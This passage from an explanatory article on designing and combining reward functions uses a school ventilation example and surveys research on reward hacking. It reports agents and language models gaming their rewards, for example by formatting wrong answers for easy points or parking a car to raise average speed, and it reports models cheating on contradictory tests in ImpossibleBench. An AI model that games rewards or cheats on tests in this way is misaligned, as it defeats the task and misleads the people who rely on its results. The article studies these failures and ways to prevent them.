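0.2w > 0.2(1 − w), and therefore w > 0.5

That rules out half of the possible weights. The designer then chooses the next question so that its break-even point lies in the middle of what remains. These answers are invented:

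| Use another 4 kW to lower carbon dioxide by | Answer | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|
| 320 ppm | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 107 ppm | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 192 ppm | Yes | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, one kilowatt counts as much in the reward as somewhere between 27 and 48 ppm. The school's written weights give w = 0.714, which makes one kilowatt equivalent to 32 ppm, within that range. Four more questions would narrow the range for w to a width of less than 0.01.

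With three terms, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer about which of two outcomes is better cuts it along a straight line. With more terms, the region is many-sided and the cut is a plane. The algorithm constructs each pair of outcomes so that the cut passes through the centre of the remaining region. For n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate.

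The procedure assumes that the trade-off is the same everywhere on the scale, that the designer knows which variables cause which, and that all the answers follow from one fixed set of weights. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. This is because every question divides the remaining region of possible weights, so some weights fit either answer. For the same reason, a mistaken answer goes unnoticed. If the staff's true w were 0.8 and they wrongly refused the 107 ppm trade, they would accept every later one, and the range would narrow toward 0.75. Asking an earlier question again in different words would be an easy check.

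People may also overlook some of the features in a question. A teacher comparing two fan speeds might think about air and noise but forget temperature, and the procedure would then treat the answer as evidence of how much warmth matters to the teacher. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows for this with a separate number for each feature in each question, which is zero when the person ignored that feature. The questions also can't be used to set a weight for an outcome that nobody listed.

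### How well the questions have worked

Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or trained agents. The closest tested method is in Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Language models propose the terms in a structured conversation, and the method then learns the weights from choices between imagined outcomes. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two respects, which the researchers expect to make them easier to compare. One version allows for noisy answers by assuming that the probability of preferring the first outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the first outcome's reward minus the second's. A single wrong answer then makes the true weights look less likely but doesn't rule them out.

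In tests on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, the method's rewards matched the true reward's ranking of simulated runs more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Giving the language model a very detailed description of the true reward often didn't produce a better reward than giving it no description. A formula or a language model answered all the method's questions, so the experiments don't show that people could answer them consistently.

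Answers from simulated users can leave the weights uncertain too. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) tried to recover the known weights of five simulated users from a limited number of their choices. The similarity between the recovered and known weights, which equals 1 when the proportions are exactly right, was 0.99 for one user who cared mostly about two of the five qualities, but only 0.87 for a user who cared equally about all five.

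*CRED* (2026) asked real people six questions per task about how a robot should move, but the instructions told them what to prefer. In a tabletop task, for example, they were to count passing over electronics twenty times as much as passing over fruit. This tests whether a method can recover weights that people have been given, which is easier than finding out whether their own preferences fit a weighted sum.

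### Counting one outcome twice

Suppose the school installs a second carbon dioxide sensor in the same room and adds a term for it, also with a weight of 0.5. The two readings rise and fall together, so each extra ppm now lowers the reward by twice as much. One kilowatt therefore offsets 16 ppm instead of 32, even though the weights on the original air term and the power term haven't changed.

Double counting is harder to notice when the terms have different names. In Shi and Knox's driving example, jerk is a proxy for collisions, and passenger satisfaction is a proxy for comfort. Passengers dislike hard braking, so one sharp stop lowers the reward through both terms. The causal graph would show this effect as an arrow from jerk to satisfaction. If jerk were the only cause of satisfaction, the selection rule could drop satisfaction. But if cabin temperature also affects satisfaction and the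 reward doesn't cover temperature, the rule may keep both terms, and the double counting remains.

Avoiding double counting can conflict with the advice to add measures that the agent can't game all at once. The school can keep that protection without double counting by combining its sensors into one estimate, such as the median of three, before applying a weight. Giving each of two sensors a weight of 0.25 would also restore the trade-off of 32 ppm, but the controller would still get half the gain from fooling one of them.

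Preference questions don't fully solve the problem. If two readings always move together in real classrooms, the staff can judge only their combined weight. How that weight is divided between them starts to matter when the controller starts moving one without the other, which happens after the staff have finished answering questions.

### Products, minimums and limits

A sum lets good scores make up for a very bad one. Take the school's value weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, again with full trust in the sensors. On a mild day with the system switched off, a classroom might be at exactly 21 °C with c = 1360 and no power use, which gives scores of 0.15 for air, 1 for temperature and 1 for power. With the fans running, it might be at c = 800, 4 degrees off target and 8 kW, which gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The sums are

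0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.575

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.55

so the stuffy room wins. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

0.15^0.5 × 1^0.3 × 1^0.2 = 0.39

0.5^0.5 × 0.6^0.3 × 0.6^0.2 = 0.55

The ventilated room now scores higher. The geometric mean still trades power against carbon dioxide, but the rate depends on the two scores. One kilowatt offsets 32 × (air score / power score) ppm, which is about 27 ppm in the ventilated room and 5 ppm in the stuffy one. If the staff would accept less extra carbon dioxide when the air is already bad, a varying rate is closer to what they want than a fixed one. A sum with a curved air term also gives a varying rate.

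Applied to the same two rooms, the gate and the constraint both require an air score of at least 0.4, which means c can be no higher than 960 ppm.

| Rule | Stuffy room | Ventilated room | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.575 | 0.55 | Good scores hide a very bad one |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.55 | One zero hides every other difference |
| Minimum of the three scores | 0.15 | 0.5 | Only the worst term gives a signal |
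| Gate: the sum if the air passes, otherwise zero | 0 | 0.55 | No guidance below the threshold |
| Hard constraint on air, sum of the other two terms | Not allowed | 0.30 | Crowding at the limit |
| Strict priority for air | Loses | Wins | Tiny gains in air outweigh everything else |

A weighted sum cannot select some outcomes, whatever its weights. Suppose a controller can achieve scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) on two terms. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5 and the balanced option scores 0.4, so changing the weights only switches between the extremes. A geometric mean picks the balanced option, because it scores that option 0.4 and both extremes zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve drug molecules, argues that properties such as how strongly a molecule binds to its target and how suitable it is as a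 drug typically trade off in this way. It therefore combines them with a geometric mean or a smoothed minimum.

A geometric mean needs a meaningful zero, though. If an engineer doubles the carbon dioxide range to 3200 ppm, the air scores become 0.575 and 0.75, and the stuffy room scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.67. Trust weights also no longer affect the ranking, because multiplying the air score by 0.6 multiplies every room's geometric mean by the same 0.77.

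When one score is zero, the product is zero whatever the other scores are, so the agent can't tell whether it is improving. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, avoids this by raising any score below a small positive floor to that floor. But improving the worst term then doesn't increase the reward until that term rises above the floor. According to the paper, a geometric mean also doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

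The minimum has no value weights, so how the terms compare depends entirely on their scaling ranges. In the ventilated room, the controller could use another 2 kW and let the temperature drift another degree without losing any reward, because the air score would still be the lowest or tied for lowest.

Gates and constraints treat air above a limit as unacceptable, but they don't distinguish 1000 ppm from 1500. On a day when a full classroom can't get below the 960 ppm limit, a bare constraint gives no way to choose the least bad failure. If the reward no longer includes an air term, the controller also gains nothing by doing better than the limit. It saves power by staying at 960 ppm, where a few extra pupils or a noisy reading will push it over. A constant sensor error, which doesn't affect the order of policies under a linear sum, now matters too. If the sensor reads 150 ppm too low, the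 true level can be 1110 ppm, so the limit needs a margin.

Strict priority ranks policies by air first and uses the other terms only to break ties. Continuous readings almost never tie, so temperature and power would hardly ever count, and the controller would run the fans at full power to remove the last ppm. Designers can soften the rule by treating all air below some ppm level as equally good, but this brings back the crowding.

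### Making a sum mean "all of these"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried to keep addition while making the total measure whether an answer is good in every respect. They worked with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, that had learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, the difference between two rewards gives the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The researchers picked a reference reward for each property and replaced every reward r with

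log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the answer to one with the reference reward. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of the new terms is the log-probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless. This holds if the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given question and answer.

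Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45 per cent chance on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer has the higher transformed sum. The transformed reward also rises little when a property that is already good improves. In the paper's setting, moving from a 99 to a 99.9 per cent chance of beating the reference would make an answer about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

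In experiments with a small language model, Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. The transformed sum more often gave answers that beat the original model's typical answer on both properties, and it balanced the two rewards better. The judge was a larger model trained on the same human choices, so it could have missed flaws in those choices. In tests with the helpfulness reward alone, using the curve with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed.

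The reference rewards now act as the weights. With a lower reference for helpfulness, helpfulness is good enough sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. The designer still has to decide how much each outcome matters, but does so by setting the references. A hand-built carbon dioxide score is also not a log-probability, so at the school the formula would be just one possible curve among many. Far below the reference that curve is nearly straight, so two terms that are both far below their references trade off almost as they do in an ordinary sum.

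### When the easy terms win

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a training run in which a plain sum of reward terms went wrong. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter language model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, plus a score for basing the answer on the retrieved text, minus penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands.

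At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. At step 1302, the run collapsed into overlong answers that the software cut off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416. According to the account, reward and accuracy diverged at step 1302, but its table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1000.

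Verma blames the structure of the sum, not its weights. Every component gave reward whether or not the answer was right, and it was easier for the agent to look like a careful researcher than to be correct. Verma says the agent learned to search a lot, but the table shows about one query per question at step 1000, which looks more like an agent avoiding the penalties for searching.

The repair made the other components depend on correctness:

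reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four components)

The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It rises smoothly, so a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good research. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. If almost every answer is wrong at the start of training, the multiplier stays at 0 and the reward provides no training signal for behaviour. In that case, Verma recommends training on worked examples first or giving partial credit.

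Once the penalties are gated, a completely wrong answer is no longer penalized for repeated searches or malformed commands. And if the other four components add up to less than about −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a wrong one with the same penalties, so the designer has to keep the penalties small.

This record comes from one practitioner, and some of the evidence is weak. The table doesn't give the number of questions behind the two accuracy figures, and the project's early tests used about 36 questions per dataset, where a score near 50 per cent can be off by 16 points either way. In a later comparison, a run that used the plain sum without the gate did worse but didn't collapse. A run rewarded for F1 alone collapsed by about step 600 and made far too many searches, which suggests the extra terms were useful.

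Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) later saw the same pattern in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on mathematics with equal weights for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8 to 9.0 per cent. A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2 points, while a correct answer with neither earns 1. An answer that meets all three criteria earns 3, so the sum still ranks the best answer first. But format and length are easy to learn, and once nearly all answers are guesses with the right format and length, too few are correct for the model to learn from.

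Their remedy recalculates the weights during training and raises them for terms that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on three sets of problems was 60.7 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent under fixed weights and 55.9 per cent before training. The format score was 70.2 instead of 94.4. This may well be a good trade-off in mathematics, but the software set how much of the format score to give up for accuracy. At the school, the method would keep raising the weight of a term that lags because the building is badly designed.

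Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared several rules directly. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and a second, easier to earn, for either using fewer than 200 tokens or giving a negative number as the answer. The negative-number reward was a deliberate flaw, since only about 5 per cent of the correct answers are negative. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

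| Rule | Short answers, 1.7B | Short answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Constraint with an adjustable penalty | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
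| Gate on correctness | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

Li and colleagues use a small model to explain why the equal sum fails. A quick guess always earns the easy reward and is correct with probability η. A serious attempt earns the easy reward with probability η and is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ measures how manageable the problem is. The guess's expected total is therefore higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the guess earns 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01. They also consider GRPO, a training method that compares answers within a group. They prove that in this model its average training dynamics end in guessing under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. An equally weighted geometric mean with a floor meets that condition and would fail too, because the floor gives a wrong guess some credit for the easy reward.

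Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reverse the order in the example, so the serious attempt scores 0.83 and the guess 0.19. But these weights failed in three of the four columns. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, which can cancel a small weight. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are short. The short answers earn 0.1 and the long ones 0. After the division, the short answers get +1 and the long ones −1, as they would with a weight of 0.5. On the smaller model, every weight tried for negative answers only delayed the collapse.

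The minimum probably failed on short answers for another reason. It gives a long correct solution a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one, so training did not reinforce writing out solutions. The gate gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. With the gate, the larger model's answers were 44 per cent shorter than with correctness alone, but its accuracy was about five points lower.

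Li and colleagues choose which reward controls the gate by training the model briefly on each reward separately and picking the one that changes its behaviour least. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a reward is sound. A designer who already knows which outcome takes priority can skip this step.

The method also assumes that one outcome takes priority, but the school wants both fresh air and warmth and puts neither first. It could instead set outer limits on both, enforced by a separate system, and let the controller trade them off inside those limits at rates the staff have agreed to. A sum would still let a good score on one make up for a bad score on the other, but only within the range of conditions the staff considered when they answered the questions.

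## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect reward

Suppose the school's fans can supply at most 10 units of outdoor air to two classrooms, a units to the first and b to the second. In this made-up example, the true value of the air is √a + √b, because extra air helps more in a stuffy room than in a fresh one. Only the first room has a sensor, so the controller's reward is a.

| a | b | Reward | True value |
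|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Until a reaches 8, the fans have spare capacity, and each extra unit of air for the first room raises both the reward and the true value. Over the whole-number values of a from 2 to 8, the correlation between the two is 0.995. Beyond 8, the controller can raise a only by taking air from the second room. The ninth unit raises the first room's contribution to the true value by 0.17 and lowers the second room's by 0.41.

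The engineers' data were accurate but came from conditions in which the rooms didn't compete for air. Training moved the controller out of those conditions.

The best split is 5 units each, with a true value of 4.47. The controller's final choice of (10, 0) has a true value of 3.16, which is still better than the starting point of (2, 2). If both rooms had started with 4 units, the true value would have fallen from 4.00 to 3.16. The same reward can therefore improve a badly run building and make a well-run one worse.

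### Outcomes that the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that all use up limited resources, and a person always prefers more of each. The agent's reward rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

The paper's first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts.

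This isn't always a disaster, as the move from (2, 2) to (10, 0) showed. The loss can be unlimited only if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Formally, the first condition requires that for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is closed and bounded. At the school, the loss is limited because the second room can't get less than zero air, and √0 is 0. If the true value were log a + log b instead, it would fall from 1.39 at (2, 2) to −2.30 at (9.99, 0.01) and keep falling without limit as b approached zero.

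Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the extra resources that increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

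The paper illustrates the result with a simulated recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two because they are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the reward contains any other pair of the four attributes, and the designer always eventually ends up worse off than at the start.

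This harm depends on competition for resources. If the second classroom had its own fan, rewarding a alone would leave b at 2 and do no harm. A designer who can't measure everything can at least check which unmeasured outcomes compete with a rewarded one for air, power, time or money.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes as they are. It then stops at (8, 2) and does no damage, but this requirement is difficult to impose when nobody has a full list of what matters. The second is for people to update the reward as the situation changes, so that it always rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity. At (8, 2) that is the air in the second room. Rewarding b would then move the controller towards (5, 5), and the staff would have to step in again before it went on to (0, 10). The guarantee of improvement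 holds only close to the current state, and only if the agent doesn't waste resources. If it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, the safest course in the model is to switch it off immediately.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Diminishing returns make the worked case more vivid, but the true value can rise and then fall without them. If the true value is the linear function a + 2b, it rises from 6 at (2, 2) to 12 at (8, 2), then falls to 10 at (10, 0).

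*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies together are a point in a high-dimensional space. A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest.

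Each policy can be represented as a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy roughly follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along that face. If training starts inside the solid and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return always rises until the path reaches a face. The path then changes direction, and the new direction may be 90 degrees or more from the true reward's, in which case the true return stops rising.

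The two classrooms show this in two dimensions. Training on the proxy a moves straight towards higher a until it reaches the line a + b = 10, then turns 45 degrees and follows the line. When the true value is a + 2b, its direction is 63 degrees from the proxy's, and moving along the line lowers it. When the true value is 2a + b, the angle is only 27 degrees, and the true value keeps rising, from 18 at (8, 2) to 20 at (10, 0). The proxy ignores b in both cases, but in the second, optimising it as far as possible does no harm.

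Each new face the path meets turns it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more and more slowly. As training continues, the true return is therefore increasingly likely to be falling.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such falls are in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random true rewards. For each true reward, they made ten proxies at different distances from it by mixing in a second random reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. We can infer little from this figure about how often engineers' rewards fail, because these rewards were random and even a tiny fall counted.

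The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers are confident that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is currently moving. If φ and θ add up to less than 90 degrees, every reward that the designers consider possible is still rising. Training should therefore stop once

cos φ < sin θ

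The left side is how much the proxy gains for a given change in behaviour, compared with the fastest possible gain. On the line where the classrooms compete, cos φ = cos 45° = 0.71. If θ is 63 degrees, sin θ is 0.89 and the rule stops training at (8, 2), before the true value a + 2b begins to fall. If θ is 27 degrees, sin θ is 0.45 and training continues.

This caution has a cost. A true value of a − 2b is also 63 degrees from the proxy, and it would have risen from 4 to 10 if training had continued. Designers who know only the angle can't tell this case from the harmful one. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. (Penalising distance from a policy already judged acceptable limits optimisation in a less exact way.)

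The rule also needs a reliable value of θ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designers think, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They could estimate θ by having experts score some of the agent's behaviour, but if they can do that regularly, they could also just stop optimising when the scores fall.

### Proxies that can never mislead

It would be easier if designers could choose a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

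J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In words, one reward ranks π′ higher and the other ranks π higher. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, so raising the return under one can never lower it under the other. Ties are allowed.

The paper begins with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create or break ties but never reverse a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Errors in the weights can also leave a proxy unhackable or make it hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth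 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These examples work because the robot has only eight possible policies. Real policies can also involve chance, and that changes the result. Suppose, in a constructed case, that three policies have these returns:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
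| Toss a coin at the start, then follow A or C | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, but it ranks the coin toss above B and the true reward does the opposite, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. The only way to rule out such reversals is to give B the same position between A and C under both rewards.

The main theorem extends this to policies that choose their actions at random in each state. If a set contains some policy and all the policies sufficiently close to it, two rewards can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that meets the first condition has no error that matters, while a reward that gives every policy the same return provides no basis for choosing between them.

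The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to all policies with a return within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to the set of all policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state but keep a small chance of trying another, as many agents do during training.

The result is weaker for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant, though the designer's own proxy may not be one of these.

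For the school, the theorem means that almost any error in the value weights makes the reward hackable if the controller can choose among all random policies. But the definition of hackable includes reversals in which the true reward barely falls, and reversals between policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if the robot could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, even though that is no cause for concern. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the reward alone, but it doesn't establish how much damage a particular reward will do.

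### Rewarding the means

Rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself is a small error that can do severe damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can make an agent stop at the step instead of continuing to the goal.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it enters an instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

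With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps for a full circuit, mostly waiting in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points per circuit, or about 0.97 per step. If the designers give 5 points for each step in the instrumental state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, then staying there forever earns 5 per step. Continuing to the goal earns 105 per circuit, or about 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

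The break-even point follows from setting the two averages equal. If the instrumental state pays x, staying is better whenever

x > εM / (1 + ε)

which is 0.99 here. A reward of less than 1 per cent of the goal's is enough to hold the agent at the intermediate step, and the rarer the goal, the smaller this percentage becomes.

For this three-state example, Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning the reward the agent can expect after reaching it. They prove that, however small the share of value, the best policy under the proxy earns an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover other environments, but the paper suggests two warning signs: the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states, and it can easily remain in a promising state that is itself unrewarding.

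A school could reward its ventilation controller for running a filter-cleaning cycle. The fans are off during the cycle, so the air gets worse, but clean filters improve the airflow for months. If the controller earns reward for every minute of cleaning, it may never end the cycle, and the fans would stay off.

In 2018, other researchers saw a similar result when they trained an agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The people giving feedback expected good things to follow when the agent reached the top of the ladder, so the learned reward was high there, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. If it had finished the level, the game would have ended and it would have received no more reward.

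The preference questions in the previous section can introduce the same error. If the staff choose cooler rooms because they expect pupils to concentrate better, their answers partly measure the value of what follows. The paper's model covers the extreme case, in which people choose between single steps according to the reward they expect afterwards. A standard learning method then produces a reward equal to the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example with a small ε, this reward traps the agent even if M is only slightly greater than 1.

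Potential-based shaping, described earlier, encourages progress without setting this trap.

### What happened as agents became more capable

Theory shows how an imperfect reward can fail, but only experiments can show how often it does. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on each of their nine flawed rewards, which covered four simulated tasks. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In the traffic task, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it raised, lowered or kept the level of social distancing each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third task it played Riverraid, and in the fourth it gave insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

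The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
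| Pandemic | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden change came when the traffic agent was rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks drove their car from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged, which earned more reward. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars on the highway drive at 25 metres per second if the car stays on the slip road, and all 21 drive at 23 if it merges. The average speed is then 23 when the car merges and 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8 when it stands still. The passengers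 in the stationary car never arrive, so the average commuting time rises sharply.

In the pandemic task, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which scored well on the training reward. The true reward also included political cost, which was high because the agents imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection.

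The glucose controller changed gradually with network size. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. Whether this counts as failure depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as low cost, for someone who can't easily afford treatment, but many patients would prefer the safer, more expensive controller.

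Sudden changes make it hard to predict failures from a trend. A designer who saw the smaller networks in the traffic task improve with size would have had no reason to expect a larger one to park its car. Pan and colleagues therefore built detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one.

The researchers also made the agents more capable in ways other than changing network size. Training longer, allowing finer control of acceleration and giving the agent better information about infections each lowered the true reward in the task where they tried it, though better information lowered it only slightly.

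### Why correlation gave little protection

Most of the flawed rewards seemed reasonable. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of each policy they examined, once very early in training and once when the proxy was at its highest. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive both times, though lower for the trained agent. The only negative correlation they found was when average speed replaced commuting time.

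Higher correlations went with less harm. The pairs with very high correlations showed no reward hacking, and those with negative correlations showed the most. But the true reward also fell for some positively correlated pairs, as it did in the two classrooms.

### Why some wrong weights did no harm

Three of the four misweighted rewards did no harm as the networks grew, compared with one of the other five. These numbers are too small to establish a rule, and nobody matched the errors for size. Such a difference is plausible, however, because a misweighted reward still includes a term for every outcome, so an agent that neglects one outcome still loses some reward.

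The best policy can also stay the same when the weights change. Suppose the school's controller has only the two fan speeds from earlier, with full trust in the sensors. The faster speed removes 50 ppm of carbon dioxide for each extra kilowatt, so the controller chooses it whenever the reward penalises one kilowatt less than 50 ppm of carbon dioxide. With a weight of 0.5 on air, it chooses the faster speed for any power weight below 0.3125. A designer who meant to write 0.2 but wrote 0.1 or 0.3 would get the same policy. In the geometric picture, each corner of the solid is the best policy for a range of reward directions, and a small error in the weights usually keeps the direction within that range.

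At the edge of the range, a tiny change in the weight switches the policy completely. The range gets narrower if the controller has more options. With twenty fan speeds instead of two, an error of 0.1 would probably change the speed, though perhaps only by one setting. An added option can also let the controller exploit the error severely. This may have happened with lane changes, where a small penalty was harmless for agents that hadn't learned to benefit from changing lanes.

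An imperfect reward can also be harmless at first and harmful later. The Riverraid reward with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm when the researchers varied the size of the network. But when they varied the length of training, the true reward at first rose with the proxy and then fell. Testing a reward on one agent, trained for one length of time, therefore doesn't show that the reward will stay harmless for a more capable agent.

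### Whether newer systems exploit rewards more

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also argue that it gets worse as models become more capable, in a survey of work on language models called *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They reason that a simple score gives the same mark to some good and some bad answers, and that stronger optimisation finds the bad ones that are easier to produce. Recent experiments only partly support this.

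The strongest evidence that more capable models generally cheat more comes from *ImpossibleBench* (2025). It gives language models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the best performer in the study, cheated on 54.0 per cent of the tasks in one set. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a developer may be able to reduce cheating while improving a model in other ways.

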